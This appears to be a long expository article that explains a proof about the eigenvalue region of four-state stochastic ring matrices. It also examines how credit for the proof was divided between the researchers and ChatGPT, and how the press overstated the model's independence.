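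The first claim of the theorem already follows. The four angles add up to 2π, so their average is π/2. None is smaller than m, so m ≤ π/2. This means that λ is not to the left of the vertical axis, so a ≥ 0. All four angles are smaller than M, so M > π/2. This means that λ − 1 is to the left of the axis, so a < 1.

A list of four angles is admissible if each angle is at least m and less than M and the angles add up to 2π. Let S be the sum of the four values of F, which Version D writes as Ψ. The remaining problem is to decide, for a given λ, whether S is zero for some admissible list.

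### Equal angles give the right edge

The right edge depends on F being strictly convex, meaning that the line segment joining any two points of its graph lies above the graph between them. A positive second derivative guarantees this.

To differentiate F, combine the formulas for t and |z + t| into

F(u) = log b − log g(u), where g(u) = b cos u + (1 − a) sin u.

Differentiating g twice gives −g, and g² + g′² equals b² + (1 − a)², which is |λ − 1|². The second derivative of F is therefore |λ − 1|²/g(u)². This is positive wherever F is defined, so F is strictly convex.

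Jensen's inequality concerns averages: for a convex function, the average of the values at several points is at least the value at the average point. The squares of 1 and 3, for instance, average 5, whereas the square of their average is 4. Here the average angle is always π/2, so the average of the four F values is at least F(π/2). At that angle the cotangent is 0 and the sine is 1, so t = 1 − a and |z + t| = b. Hence, for every admissible list,

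S ≥ 4 log(b/(1 − a)).

If S is zero for some list, the logarithm cannot be positive, so b ≤ 1 − a, which is the bound a + b ≤ 1.

By strict convexity, S takes its smallest value only when all four angles equal π/2. That value is zero on the segment from 1 to i, so a nonreal point there can be an eigenvalue only of a ring whose four states have the same probability of staying put. For example, the coin-tossing ring is the only four-state ring with the eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.5i.

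### How large the sum can become

The left edge depends on the other extreme, the most uneven list, in which three angles equal m and the fourth is U = 2π − 3m. This list is possible only if U < M, that is, if 3m + M > 2π.

Suppose that 3m + M ≤ 2π. Let the fourth angle approach M from below and divide what remains of 2π equally among the other three. Each of those approaches (2π − M)/3. That limit is at least m, by assumption, and it is less than M because M is greater than π/2, so the list is admissible once the fourth angle is close enough to M. (Version D prints a different reason why the three stay below M, which can fail when M is near π/2, but the claim itself is correct.)

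As the fourth angle approaches M, its probability t₄ shrinks towards 0. The length |z + t₄| approaches |λ − 1|, but −log t₄ grows without limit. The other three F values stay bounded, so S can be made arbitrarily large, which is Lemma 2. In terms of the chain, state 4's contribution to the sum grows without limit as the chain becomes less likely to leave that state.

Now suppose that 3m + M > 2π, which the team calls the tight regime. Then U < M, and because m ≤ π/2, we also have U ≥ π/2 ≥ m. The list (U, m, m, m) is therefore admissible. No admissible list contains an angle larger than U, so every angle is at least M − U below M, where F tends to infinity.

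To prove that this list gives the largest sum, Version D uses Karamata's inequality, which needs an exact definition of "more spread out". One list of four numbers majorizes another if both have the same total and the first list's largest number, the sum of its two largest and the sum of its three largest are each at least as big as their counterparts in the second. For a strictly convex function such as F, the sum of the function's values over the first list is then larger, unless both lists contain the same numbers.

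Checking the comparisons takes three lines. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ v₄ now stand for the angles of any admissible list in descending order. Since none is smaller than m,

- v₁ = 2π − (v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ≤ 2π − 3m = U
- v₁ + v₂ = 2π − (v₃ + v₄) ≤ 2π − 2m = U + m
- v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 2π − v₄ ≤ 2π − m = U + 2m

So (U, m, m, m) majorizes every admissible list. This implies Lemma 3, which states that in the tight regime, the largest value of S is 3F(m) + F(U), reached only when three angles equal m and one equals U.

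Verbeken and Ginis get the same result without Karamata's inequality, using only convexity. They write each angle as m plus an extra amount. The four extras are nonnegative and always total 2π − 4m. Any way of dividing that total is a weighted average of the four extreme ways, in which one angle gets all of it. By convexity, S is at most the same weighted average of its values at the extremes, which are all equal because the four extreme lists of angles differ only in order.

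If an angle equals m, there is no waiting in its state. The extreme lists therefore correspond to rings in which waiting is possible in at most one state. Ran and Teng had obtained their curve from the matrices of these rings.

### The factorisation behind G

The next task is to express the largest sum in terms of a and b. For an angle m, the probability t is 1 and z + t equals λ, so F(m) = log |λ|.

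For U = 2π − 3m, one needs the sine and cosine of 3m, and the cube of λ supplies them. Cubing a complex number triples its angle and cubes its length, and multiplying out (a + ib)³ gives the real part a(a² − 3b²) and the imaginary part b(3a² − b²). Dividing these by |λ|³ gives cos 3m and sin 3m. Going from 3m to 2π − 3m keeps the cosine and reverses the sign of the sine, so

sin U = b(b² − 3a²)/|λ|³ and cos U = a(a² − 3b²)/|λ|³.

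Since U lies between 0 and π, its sine is positive, and so b² > 3a² throughout the tight regime. Putting both expressions into the formulas for |z + t| and t gives

|z + t| = |λ|³/(b² − 3a²) and t = N/(b² − 3a²), where N = 4a³ − 3a² − 4ab² + b².

The probability t is positive because U is less than M, so N is positive too. The factor b² − 3a² cancels when one length is divided by the other, which leaves F(U) = log(|λ|³/N). Adding three times log |λ| gives

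largest value of S = log(|λ|⁶/N).

This is at least zero exactly when |λ|⁶ ≥ N. So far there is no trace of Ran and Teng's polynomial. It enters through an identity that holds for all real a and b:

|λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|² G(a, b).

The identity is easiest to check with r = a² + b², the square of |λ|. In terms of r,

- |λ − 1|² = r + (1 − 2a)
- G = r² − (1 − 2a)r + 4a²
- N = (1 − 4a)r − 4a² + 8a³

Multiplying the first two expressions cancels the r² terms and gives r³ + (4a − 1)r + 4a² − 8a³. This equals r³ − N, where r³ = |λ|⁶.

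Since λ is not 1, the factor |λ − 1|² is positive, so |λ|⁶ − N has the same sign as G. In the tight regime, the largest value of S is therefore at least zero exactly when G(a, b) ≥ 0. If λ is an eigenvalue, S is zero for some list, so its largest value is at least zero and therefore G(a, b) ≥ 0.

The point λ = 0.1 + 0.3i, for which G = −0.03, shows how a point can be ruled out as an eigenvalue. Here 3m + M is about 6.57, so the point belongs to the tight regime. Since |λ|² = 0.1, |λ|⁶ = 0.001, while N = 0.028. Their difference is −0.027, which agrees with the identity because |λ − 1|²G = 0.9 × (−0.03) = −0.027. The largest possible value of S is log(0.001/0.028), about −3.33, and the smallest, by Jensen's inequality, is 4 log(0.3/0.9), about −4.39. For any choice of the four waiting probabilities whose angles have the right total, S therefore lies between these two negative numbers and cannot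 be zero.

### Why the left edge has no gap

This establishes G ≥ 0 only in the tight regime. Outside it, S has no largest value to compare with zero. If a point with a + b < 1 and negative G lay outside the tight regime, S would be negative at equal angles and positive for some other list, so the point would be an eigenvalue and the conjecture would be false. Lemma 4 rules this out, because it states that if 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and G(a, b) ≤ 0, then 3m + M > 2π.

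The proof treats G as a quadratic in s = b²:

G = s² − (1 − 2a − 2a²)s + (a² + a)² + 2a².

The graph of this quadratic opens upwards, so G can be zero or negative only at its roots or between them. Its discriminant is (1 + 2a)(1 − 6a), and real roots exist only if a ≤ 1/6. In that case b² is at least the smaller root,

s₋ = ½[1 − 2a − 2a² − √((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a))].

If a = 0, then λ lies on the vertical axis, m = π/2 and M = π − arctan b. Therefore 3m + M = 5π/2 − arctan b, which is greater than 2π because arctan b is less than π/2.

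For positive a, the plan is to compare tangents instead of angles. Tangents repeat every half turn, so the comparison is safe only once it is clear in which half turn the angle 3m lies. That is why Version D first shows that b² > 3a². It is enough that s₋ > 3a², which rearranges to

1 − 2a − 8a² > √((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)).

The left-hand side is positive for these values of a, so we can square both sides, and its square exceeds the square of the right-hand side by 32a³ + 64a⁴. So b/a > √3, m > π/3, and 3m lies between π and 3π/2.

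Since M = π − arctan(b/(1 − a)), the inequality 3m + M > 2π means that 3m − π is greater than arctan(b/(1 − a)). Both of these angles lie between 0 and π/2, where the tangent increases, and subtracting π does not change a tangent. The inequality is therefore equivalent to tan 3m > b/(1 − a). With the sine and cosine of 3m from above, it becomes

b(b² − 3a²)/(a(3b² − a²)) > b/(1 − a).

Both denominators are positive. Dividing by b, cross-multiplying and collecting terms turns this into N > 0, with the same N as before.

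It remains to show that N is positive. Written as

N = (1 − 4a)b² − a²(3 − 4a),

it increases with b², because a is less than 1/4, and it is zero at b² = s₀, where s₀ = a²(3 − 4a)/(1 − 4a). As b² is at least s₋, it suffices that s₋ > s₀. Multiplying by 2(1 − 4a) and rearranging leads to

1 − 6a + 16a³ > (1 − 4a)√((1 + 2a)(1 − 6a)).

Neither side is negative, so squaring is again allowed. The squares are

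- left: 1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴ + 256a⁶
- right: 1 − 12a + 36a² + 32a³ − 192a⁴

They differ by 256a⁶, which is positive. That proves Lemma 4.

The curve 3m + M = 2π lies slightly to the right of the curve G = 0. At height b = 0.5, G changes sign at a ≈ 0.165, the tight regime ends at a ≈ 0.178, and the right edge of the region is at a = 0.5. Most of the region is therefore outside the tight regime, which covers only a thin strip inside the left edge and everything to the left of that edge.

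Version D states that G is positive for every a ≥ 1/6, but at a = 1/6 the discriminant is zero and G vanishes at b² = 11/36. This point is the rightmost tip of the curve and an eigenvalue of the ring with α = 5/6 and β = γ = δ = 0. Omitting it does not affect the proof, because every inequality in the argument still holds at a = 1/6. Vagenende and colleagues also omit this point in their May 2026 write-up.

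Lemma 4 took the team longer than any other part of the proof, but it follows quickly from the factorisation. If G ≤ 0, the identity |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²G implies, without any square roots, that N is at least |λ|⁶ and therefore positive. When a ≤ 1/6, a positive N implies that b² > s₀. Since s₀ > 3a² for every positive a in this range, the condition that makes the tangents comparable also holds. Version D proves Lemma 4 before deriving the identity, and neither it nor the May write-up uses this shortcut.

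The 256a⁶ has the same origin. For a given a, G is zero at two values of r, and their product is 4a², the constant term of G as a quadratic in r. By the identity, N equals r³ at both, so the product of the two values of N is (4a²)³, or 64a⁶. The difference between the two squares above is four times that product, or 256a⁶. The long calculation in Lemma 4 in effect rederives a result that already follows from the factorisation.

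### Building a ring for a given point

The other half of the theorem is the converse, that every point in the region is an eigenvalue of some ring.

On the right edge, four equal probabilities do the job. On the curve G = 0, Lemma 4 puts the point in the tight regime, where the largest value of S is exactly zero. By Lemma 3, S reaches that value only when three angles equal m and one equals U. Translated back, three states never wait and the fourth moves on with probability N/(b² − 3a²). This determines the ring completely, apart from which of the four states is the one that waits. Versions A and B use this argument. Version D instead solves the eigenvalue equation for α and requires the result to be real, as in the earlier derivation of the curve. The factorisation appears here for a second time, because the imaginary part of α is

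b|λ − 1|²G(a, b)/|λ³ − 1|².

Version D then shows that the eigenvalue travels along the curve from i towards 0 as α increases from 0 towards 1.

The ring with α = 1/2 and β = γ = δ = 0 makes a good test, because the answer is known in advance. Its eigenvalue above the real axis is λ ≈ 0.1195 + 0.8138i, and G is zero there up to rounding. Suppose one knew only λ. Its angle m is about 1.425, and M is about 2.396, so 3m + M ≈ 6.67. This is more than 6.283, and the point is in the tight regime, as Lemma 4 requires. The large angle is U = 2π − 3m ≈ 2.008, and the formula for t gives

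t = 0.8138 × cot 2.008 + 0.8805 ≈ −0.3805 + 0.8805 = 0.5.

The fourth state moves on or stays with probability 1/2 each, which recovers the original ring. The logarithms also balance, since 3F(m) + F(U) = 0, with F(m) ≈ −0.1953 and F(U) ≈ 0.5860.

For a point strictly inside the region, with a + b < 1 and G > 0, Version D uses the intermediate value theorem, by which a quantity that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between.

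1. Begin with four equal angles. The sum S is then 4 log(b/(1 − a)), which is negative because b is less than 1 − a.
2. Find an admissible list for which S is positive. In the tight regime (U, m, m, m) is such a list, since G > 0 makes log(|λ|⁶/N) positive. Otherwise Lemma 2 provides one, because S has no upper limit.
3. Move in a straight line from the equal list to the positive one. Each list on the way is an average of the two, so its angles stay between m and M and still add up to 2π.
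4. S changes continuously along this line, so it is zero for some list on it. Lemma 1 converts that list into a ring with the eigenvalue λ.

At the point 0.2 + 0.5i, for example, m ≈ 1.190 and M ≈ 2.583, so 3m + M ≈ 6.15, which is less than 2π. The point therefore lies outside the tight regime, and S has no upper limit. The formula log(|λ|⁶/N) is undefined here because N ≈ −0.038. Four equal angles give S = 4 log(0.5/0.8) ≈ −1.88. In the table, the fourth angle increases towards M while the other three stay equal to each other.

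| Fourth angle | 1.571 | 2.000 | 2.300 | 2.450 | 2.496 | 2.550 | 2.580 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the other three | 1.571 | 1.428 | 1.328 | 1.278 | 1.262 | 1.244 | 1.234 |
| Sum S | −1.88 | −1.68 | −1.11 | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 3.35 |

The sum rises slowly at first and then steeply as the fourth angle nears 2.583, passing through zero at about 2.496. For that angle, the formula for t gives a probability of about 0.136 of moving on, and for each of the other three it gives about 0.959. The chain therefore stays put with probability 0.864 in one state and 0.041 in each of the others. This is the ring given for 0.2 + 0.5i when the conjecture was introduced.

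The lists at both ends of the line in this construction have three equal angles, and so does every list between them. Three of the four states can therefore always have the same waiting probability. Verbeken and Ginis later proved this for rings of every length. Vagenende and colleagues instead reach the interior points along straight lines from the eigenvalue 1 to the curve.

### From the theorem to Conjecture 20

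Conjecture 20 requires a and G to be strictly positive for rings in which every state sometimes waits. The proof in Version D ends with the weaker inequalities, but the strict ones follow from its results.

In such a ring each t is less than 1, and all four angles are greater than m. Their average, π/2, is therefore greater than m, and a is positive.

The proof that G > 0 again has two cases. Outside the tight regime, it follows from Lemma 4, since G ≤ 0 would put the point inside that regime. In the tight regime, S reaches its maximum only when three angles equal m. This ring has no angle equal to m, and its list gives S = 0, so the maximum must be greater than zero. Hence |λ|⁶ > N, and G > 0 by the factorisation. The remaining requirement, that λ lie in K<sub>4</sub>, holds by definition for every stochastic 4×4 matrix.

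Rings with small positive β, γ and δ have eigenvalues arbitrarily close to the curve but never on it, because a point on the curve is an eigenvalue only of rings in which at least three states never wait.

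## February and March 2026: what the model did and what people did

Verbeken and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026 with a list of who had contributed what. About three weeks later, their university divided the credit for the same work differently, announcing that ChatGPT had solved the problem independently.

### The division of labour

Verbeken and colleagues credit four kinds of work to people and four to ChatGPT, in most cases with a reference to a chat.

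| Work | Credited to | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and stating the target theorem | People | Transcript 1 (rerun) |
| Finding errors and listing what still needed proof | People | No chat named |
| Running parallel chats on the same gap and keeping track of versions | People | Versions A–D |
| Settling the final sign and angle conditions and the long algebra | People | Transcripts 5 and 6 |
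| The roadmap: switch to angles, then find the extremes of a sum | ChatGPT | Transcript 1 (rerun) |
| Symbolic manipulation, including confirmation of the key factorisation | ChatGPT | Transcript 5 |
| Rewriting the proof as small claims with explicit dependencies | ChatGPT | Transcript 7 |
| Reviews that exposed missing conditions | ChatGPT | Transcript 2 (rerun) |

It is unclear who first spotted two errors in Version A, one in its handling of angles and one in its proof of Lemma 2. The team cites both as examples of human error detection. Yet it describes Transcript 3, a review of the first draft in a chat with ChatGPT, as a list of gaps that includes both errors, and Transcript 6 as a fresh critique that confirmed them. The mathematicians may have spotted the errors and asked the model for a second opinion. Or the model may have spotted them and the mathematicians judged that it was right,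 in which case the team gives the model too little credit.

The factorisation |λ|⁶ − N = |λ − 1|²G, which links the largest possible sum to Ran and Teng's polynomial, also has an unclear origin. Verbeken and colleagues write in their chronology that ChatGPT "produced" it, citing Transcript 5, but in their list they credit the model only with confirming it. The identity already appears in Version A, whereas Transcript 5 belongs to the later work on Lemma 4, so none of the published chats covers its discovery.

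The human work is harder to trace than the model's because all seven transcripts are conversations with ChatGPT. They include a calculation that a mathematician did on paper only if someone typed it into a chat. The drafts show that a step changed but rarely show who changed it.

According to the statement of author contributions, all five authors conceived the main idea of the study, and Verbeken co-constructed the proof with ChatGPT. Verbeken, Vagenende and Guerry reviewed and validated the final version; Vagenende and Guerry had both co-authored earlier work with Verbeken. Algaba and Verbeken drafted the paper, and everyone revised it.

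### The verification bottleneck

ChatGPT could produce a new draft quickly, but someone still had to check it. Verbeken and colleagues describe a "narrow but expensive" bottleneck, with most of the iteration time going into a small number of steps, above all Lemma 4 and a few factorisations on which the rest depends.

These steps are slow because a mistake in them is easy to overlook. Squaring both sides of an inequality, for example, is safe only if neither side is negative, since −3 is less than 2 but 9 is greater than 4. A proof that omits the sign check looks the same whether or not the signs are right, so the reader has to work them out. Lemma 4 has two such squarings and a comparison of tangents that is valid only for angles in a certain range.

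When the team found a gap, it put the same question to several separate chats and treated the answers as competing repairs. It accepted a repair if it could check the argument independently, or if separate chats arrived at the same one. The second test is weaker because copies of one model can share a mistake. None of the seven published chats matches the description of a rejected repair, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model offered a bad one.

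The team also pasted drafts into new chats and asked for a list of gaps. This worked well while large gaps remained. After that, repeated requests for "hypercritical" reviews mostly produced complaints about style and some false alarms. The model kept objecting when the proof was essentially finished, so the mathematicians had to decide when to stop. They also kept old versions, because rewriting one part sometimes reintroduced errors elsewhere, such as a changed symbol or a missing sign condition.

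Verbeken and colleagues recommend two kinds of software for the slowest work. A computer algebra system, which manipulates formulas exactly, could expand both sides of the factorisation and confirm at once that they agree. A certified inequality checker divides a range of values into short intervals and computes guaranteed bounds for an expression on each. It could show, for instance, that 1 − 6a + 16a³ stays positive for a between 0 and 1/6, where its smallest value is about 0.07.

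The last inequality in Lemma 4 needs the first kind of tool, exact algebra. Its two sides are equal at a = 0, and at a = 0.01 their squares differ by only about a quarter of a billionth. A checker that relies on numerical bounds could never finish the interval that touches zero. Exact algebra avoids this problem because the difference between the squares is 256a⁶. The team had such a tool available, since ChatGPT ran algebra checks in Python in Transcript 1.

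Software would have sped up this calculation but would not have shown that most of it was unnecessary. As the derivation above showed, Lemma 4 follows in a few lines from the factorisation in the first draft, so at least part of the bottleneck came from checking a needlessly long argument. The team set up the dedicated review of Lemma 4 to look for hidden sign and angle errors "rather than proposing new structure", which may be why nobody noticed the shorter argument.

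Verbeken and colleagues do not report how many hours they spent, how many chats they opened or what share of the time Lemma 4 took. Verbeken's remark that the work was surprisingly efficient may well be right, but there are no figures to check it against.

### Why the team did not use Lean

A proof assistant such as Lean would have addressed the problem of hidden gaps directly. If Lean accepts a proof, the remaining doubts concern the statement and Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking. Verbeken and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but note that people have found bugs in the kernels of some proof assistants.

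The team nevertheless decided against the extra work of formalising the proof, which would have meant expressing the optimisation over angles, the convexity and majorisation arguments and the long inequalities using a proof assistant's libraries. They also wanted to publish a proof that people can read, whereas a formalisation would have produced a script for a computer.

The effort required was a fair reason for a small team not to formalize the proof in early 2026. The other reason is less convincing, because a team can publish a readable proof and a formal one side by side. After three mathematicians had validated Version D, it still contained the two harmless slips noted earlier, in Lemma 2 and at a = 1/6, both of which Lean would have rejected.

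### Advice for others

The team ends its discussion with five recommendations for anyone who wants to work this way:

1. Choose a problem with a definite target theorem and a familiar type of argument to start from.
2. Turn vague criticism into a list of specific obligations, such as a sign check before squaring or a separate look at the endpoints.
3. Ask for repairs in several separate chats and adopt only those you can verify.
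4. Keep every version of the draft, and recheck whatever depends on a step after changing it.
5. Leave long expansions and inequality checks to software, and save human time for concepts and boundary cases.

These recommendations are sensible, but they are based on one success. The team did not compare parallel chats with a single long one, or numbered claims with ordinary prose, so nobody knows which habit mattered most. The team followed the fifth recommendation only in part, and based it on the work that had taken too long.

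The first recommendation also limits how far the result generalizes. Verbeken and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied a single problem with strong "prior scaffolding", meaning that the boundary had already been conjectured and a method was known. They did not test problems without it. An experienced researcher can often supply this scaffolding, but for many open problems, finding it is the hard part.

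### What the university announced

VUB wrote in the headline of its 16 March 2026 news item that ChatGPT can "autonomously" provide proofs. In the subtitle, it credited the Data Analytics Lab, which it said had solved the conjecture "with" a commercial language model. VUB then wrote in the first paragraph that the model "could independently solve a mathematical problem", and further down that it "largely developed the structure of the evidence itself, with minimal human intervention".

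The item also describes human experts as essential for checking correctness and closing formal gaps, and quotes Algaba as saying that "the bottleneck then becomes human verification". None of the three researchers quoted by name uses the word "independently", and Verbeken speaks of a program that could "help me prove" things. The word appears in the opening paragraph and in an unattributed quotation from a "short description", which calls the lab "one of the first" to show that a commercial model can do this. The odd phrase "structure of the evidence" suggests that VUB translated the text from Dutch, where *bewijs* means both proof and evidence, so some of the emphasis may have come from the translation.

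Phys.org published the announcement the same day under the headline *ChatGPT can provide original mathematical proofs, researchers show* (Steenhoudt, 2026). Frans Steenhoudt is VUB's press contact for science and research, so this version also came from the university, but its headline did not include "autonomously".

Other outlets made stronger claims. SciTechDaily wrote that the model had solved the problem "on its own". Techno-Science's *A first* said the model had "autonomously solved" it, and the headline changed "one of the first" to "a first". Roya News' *ChatGPT Solves Previously Unproven Geometry Problem* called the work the first evidence that a commercial model can independently produce original proofs, and it mislabelled a question about the eigenvalues of matrices as geometry. SciTechDaily and Roya News also reported that people had checked the result.

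Neither VUB nor SciTechDaily explained what Ran and Teng had conjectured, and one SciTechDaily reader complained about the omission. Without the statement, readers could not tell that the boundary of the region had already been proposed when the chats began, or that a method for similar problems had existed since 1946.

No mathematician outside the team appears to have assessed the proof in public. VUB quoted only Verbeken, Ginis and Algaba, and SciTechDaily repeated those quotations. Eleven days after the announcement, the mathematicians Emily Riehl and Daniel Litt were guests on Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), but the programme's description does not mention the Brussels case. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) does not mention it either, but reports that AI systems produce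 proofs faster than qualified people can check them. This is a plausible reason for the lack of public assessment, since a modest theorem about 4×4 matrices would be a low priority for checking.

### Did ChatGPT solve it independently?

VUB's wording has serious support. In the rerun of the first chat, the model produced a roadmap from a theorem and a pointer to a classical method, and the main line of that roadmap remained to the end. Version A already has the angles, the function F, the division into two cases, all four lemmas and the factorisation. The later drafts correct and expand this argument without replacing it. The hardest part, the left edge of the region, needed several ideas that do not appear in the team's description of its prompts.

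A doctoral student in the model's place would normally get much of the credit for the proof. The supervisor would have chosen the problem, stated the theorem and recommended a paper from 1946, but the student would have produced a five-page argument with the right structure, even if the supervisor found some errors in it.

But a supervisor who also repaired the errors and decided when the proof was complete would be a co-author, and the contribution statement uses the word "co-constructed". The roadmap had a fatal gap and the first full draft contained errors. By the team's account, people did most of the work of turning a good structure into a complete proof. The model could not tell when the proof was complete, as the false alarms in the late reviews show.

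People had also narrowed the search before it began by supplying the theorem and the method. A SciTechDaily reader compared this to the scene in Plato where well-chosen questions lead an untaught boy to a result in geometry. The comparison is unfair to ChatGPT, which gave far more than yes-or-no answers, but it does show that nobody can tell from a guided conversation alone how much the guidance contributed.

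A run without hints would help separate the two. Someone could give ChatGPT-5.2 only Conjecture 20, as Ran and Teng stated it, in several new chats with memory and web search off, and ask specialists to grade the answers. The team reports no such run. Newer models are less suitable for the test because the proof has been online since February 2026 and may be in their training data. The missing early chats and the unreported results on other problems add to the uncertainty. If the model failed on nine similar problems before this one, the claim that it "can independently develop original mathematical proofs" would describe its best result rather than its typical one.

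Physics World reports a case from the spring of 2026 in which the word does fit. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. The model found a correct proof that takes less than a page.

The Brussels researchers used more modest words when writing for specialists. In their May 2026 write-up of the theorem, Vagenende and colleagues disclose "partial assistance from a large language model" and mention human verification of the critical steps. Verbeken spoke on related problems at Virginia Tech that month. The talk's abstract, *Spectrally Complete Subsets and Eigenvalue Regions of classes of Stochastic Matrices* (Verbeken and Ginis, 2026), says that AI helped find extreme families of monotone matrices and useful inequalities, which the researchers then verified rigorously. "Partial assistance" probably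 understates the role of a model that supplied most of the structure, but it fits the published chats and drafts better than "independently", which applies at most to the assembly of the argument.

### Was there anything new in the proof?

In the VUB announcement, Ginis said that many people think the creativity of such systems is "fundamentally limited to reformulations of their training data", and that he was glad the work could "dispel that misconception". Novelty is the first limitation listed in the paper, which he co-authored. The strategy "stayed within a classical Dmitriev–Dynkin/Jensen–Karamata template", and the model's main contribution was to assemble this template and adapt it to the ring.

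Both statements can be true if "reformulation" means restating something that already exists. Ran and Teng's conjecture was open, so as far as anyone knows there was no proof to restate. Adapting the template also took more than renaming variables, because the argument had to allow for the missing maximum outside the tight regime, show that the left edge never enters that case, and connect a logarithm to Ran and Teng's polynomial. Mathematicians often publish adaptations of this kind without being accused of paraphrase.

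If "reformulation" also covers new combinations of known methods, the case proves much less. Dmitriev and Dynkin had used angles and convexity for the unrestricted problem, and an English translation of their paper has been available since 1972 in the appendix to Joanne Swift's master's thesis at McGill University. The inequalities of Jensen and Karamata are standard. Even the factorisation was partly predictable, because once Lemma 3 shows that the extreme rings are the ones with a single waiting state, the condition for a zero maximum has to reproduce the curve that Ran and Teng had already found for those rings. The team had also pointed to the classical method, so it is not clear that the model chose the template itself.

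Price's result is better evidence for Ginis's general point than the Brussels proof is. According to Physics World, Erdős and other mathematicians had approached that Erdős problem through probability theory, and the model used an entirely different approach. In the Brussels case, the model used the approach it had been given, although this did lead to a new result.

### A similar argument from physics

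Another paper, *Cycle affinity and winding localize eigenvalues of Markov generators* (Kolchinsky, Ohga and Ito, 2026), offers a partial check on where the Brussels argument came from. It covers Markov chains in continuous time, where transitions have rates instead of probabilities per step. In the paper's rings, the chain can also move backwards. The affinity of a ring measures how strongly it is driven in one direction. It is the sum, over all links, of the logarithm of the ratio of the forward rate to the backward rate.

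Their proof begins, like the Brussels one, with the ratios between neighbouring entries of an eigenvector, whose angles add up to a whole number w of full turns. Kolchinsky and colleagues write the affinity as a sum of values of a strictly convex function of each ratio's angle and the logarithm of its length. Jensen's inequality then shows that, for a given eigenvalue and number of turns, the affinity is smallest when all the ratios are equal. For a ring of n states with affinity A and a nonreal eigenvalue μ, this gives

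|Im μ| / (−Re μ) ≤ tanh(A/2n) cot(πw/n),

where Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. Equality holds only if all forward rates are the same and all backward rates are the same.

The Brussels ring is the special case with four states and no backward moves. The affinity is then infinite, so the hyperbolic tangent equals 1. The only possible value of w is 1, and the cotangent of π/4 is also 1. In the discrete-time ring, μ corresponds to λ − 1, so the inequality becomes b ≤ 1 − a, which gives the right edge of the region. The condition for equality also matches, because only rings with four equal probabilities reach that edge.

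Kolchinsky and colleagues prove a second inequality by mirroring the argument. For the four-state ring it implies b ≤ 1 + a, which already holds throughout the region. They have no counterpart to the Karamata step or the curve G = 0, so the resemblance is limited to the edge that was already known. Verbeken and Ginis acknowledge the resemblance in their later paper on rings of any length, and point out that they also had to find the full range of the sum and build the matrices.

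Kolchinsky and colleagues posted their paper in May 2026, about three months after the Brussels preprint, so ChatGPT-5.2 cannot have learned the argument with angles and Jensen's inequality from it. Their 2023 paper was not the source either. In it, the same three researchers proved a version of the first inequality with a different technique, based on the isoperimetric inequality, which relates the length of a closed curve to the area inside it.

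This does not make the Brussels argument original, since the work of Dmitriev and Dynkin remains an obvious source. The physicists may not have found the same idea without AI, either. They write in their acknowledgements that they derived several of the proofs "with assistance from ChatGPT Pro", but don't say which. If this was one of them, two teams obtained closely related arguments with ChatGPT's help within a few months, which would suggest that the model tends to produce this combination. If the physicists found it themselves, it was a natural idea for specialists. Either way, the part of the proof that the two papers share looks more like a standard move than an invention.

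## May to November 2026: the proof is written up and extended

On 7 May 2026 Vagenende and colleagues posted the proof as a mathematics paper. In February it had been an appendix to a paper about chatbots. Four of the five February authors, all except Ginis, signed the new paper, with Vagenende as first author.

### The May write-up

The theorem is the one from Version D, with the same inequalities and converse. Vagenende and colleagues add the real eigenvalues, so their final statement describes the whole spectral region. They keep most of the proof, with almost no changes to the angles, the two convexity inequalities or the long calculation in Lemma 4.

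The main change is in how the proof reaches points inside the region, for which Version D used the intermediate value theorem. The May proof starts with a ring that has an eigenvalue μ and makes the whole chain pause before each step with probability 1 − l. Each probability α of staying put becomes 1 − l + lα, so the result is again a ring. It has the eigenvalue 1 − l + lμ, which lies on the line segment between 1 and μ. Rings already reach every point of the left curve, and the segments from that curve to 1 fill the region.

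The line from 1 through 0.2 + 0.5i meets the curve at about 0.166 + 0.521i. This is an eigenvalue of the ring in which one state waits with probability 0.858 and the other three never wait. Adding a pause with probability 0.041 moves the eigenvalue to 0.2 + 0.5i and changes the waiting probabilities to 0.864 for the first state and 0.041 for the other three. Version D's method gave the same ring but needed a numerical search along a list of angles.

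Version D gave a wrong reason in Lemma 2 for why three equal angles stay below M. Vagenende and colleagues have removed it, but their correction is incomplete. They now write that the assumption 3m + M ≤ 2π puts the three angles in the permitted range. That assumption guarantees only that the angles are at least m. Keeping them below M also requires M to be greater than π/2, which the lemma does not assume. As printed, the lemma fails at λ = 2 + i, for example, where no four permitted angles add up to 2π. The theorem is unaffected because the May proof never uses the lemma, which Version D needed for the interior points. The outline near the start of the paper still describes the old argument for those points, apparently a leftover from an earlier draft.

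The paper briefly discloses "partial assistance" from AI, as quoted earlier, and refers readers to the February paper for the details. The model's name appears only in the reference list, as part of the February paper's title.

There is no sign that a journal had accepted the paper by the autumn. When Verbeken and Ginis posted their proof of the Karpelevich theorem in September, they still cited the paper as a preprint, although they gave journal details for the team's earlier work on monotone matrices.

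### Rings of any length

In June, Verbeken and Ginis extended the result to rings with any number n of states, and revised the paper on 13 September. The first steps carry over directly. There are now n angles between m and M, and the values of F at these angles must again add up to zero.

With four states, the angles had to add up to one full turn, but with n states they can add up to k full turns, where k is any whole number from 1 up to but not including n/2. A ring of five states, for example, allows one turn or two. k is the number of times the entries of the eigenvector turn around zero during one trip round the ring, and each value of k defines what Verbeken and Ginis call a branch.

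Each branch resembles the four-state region. The sum is smallest when all angles equal 2πk/n, which gives a straight segment from 1 to the root of unity at that angle. If the sum has a maximum, it occurs when all angles but one equal m. This gives a curve from the root of unity to 0, which comes from rings in which at most one state ever waits.

The branches overlap, so parts of these segments and curves lie inside the combined region. To find which parts form its boundary, Verbeken and Ginis consider rays from the point 1. The angle M is constant on each ray, while m grows with the distance from 1. Each branch that meets a ray covers the ray from 1 out to some last point. For branch k, the angle m of that last point is greater than (2k − 1)π/(n − 1) and at most 2πk/n. These ranges increase with k and do not overlap, so among the branches that meet a ray, the one with the largest k reaches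 furthest, and its last point is on the boundary.

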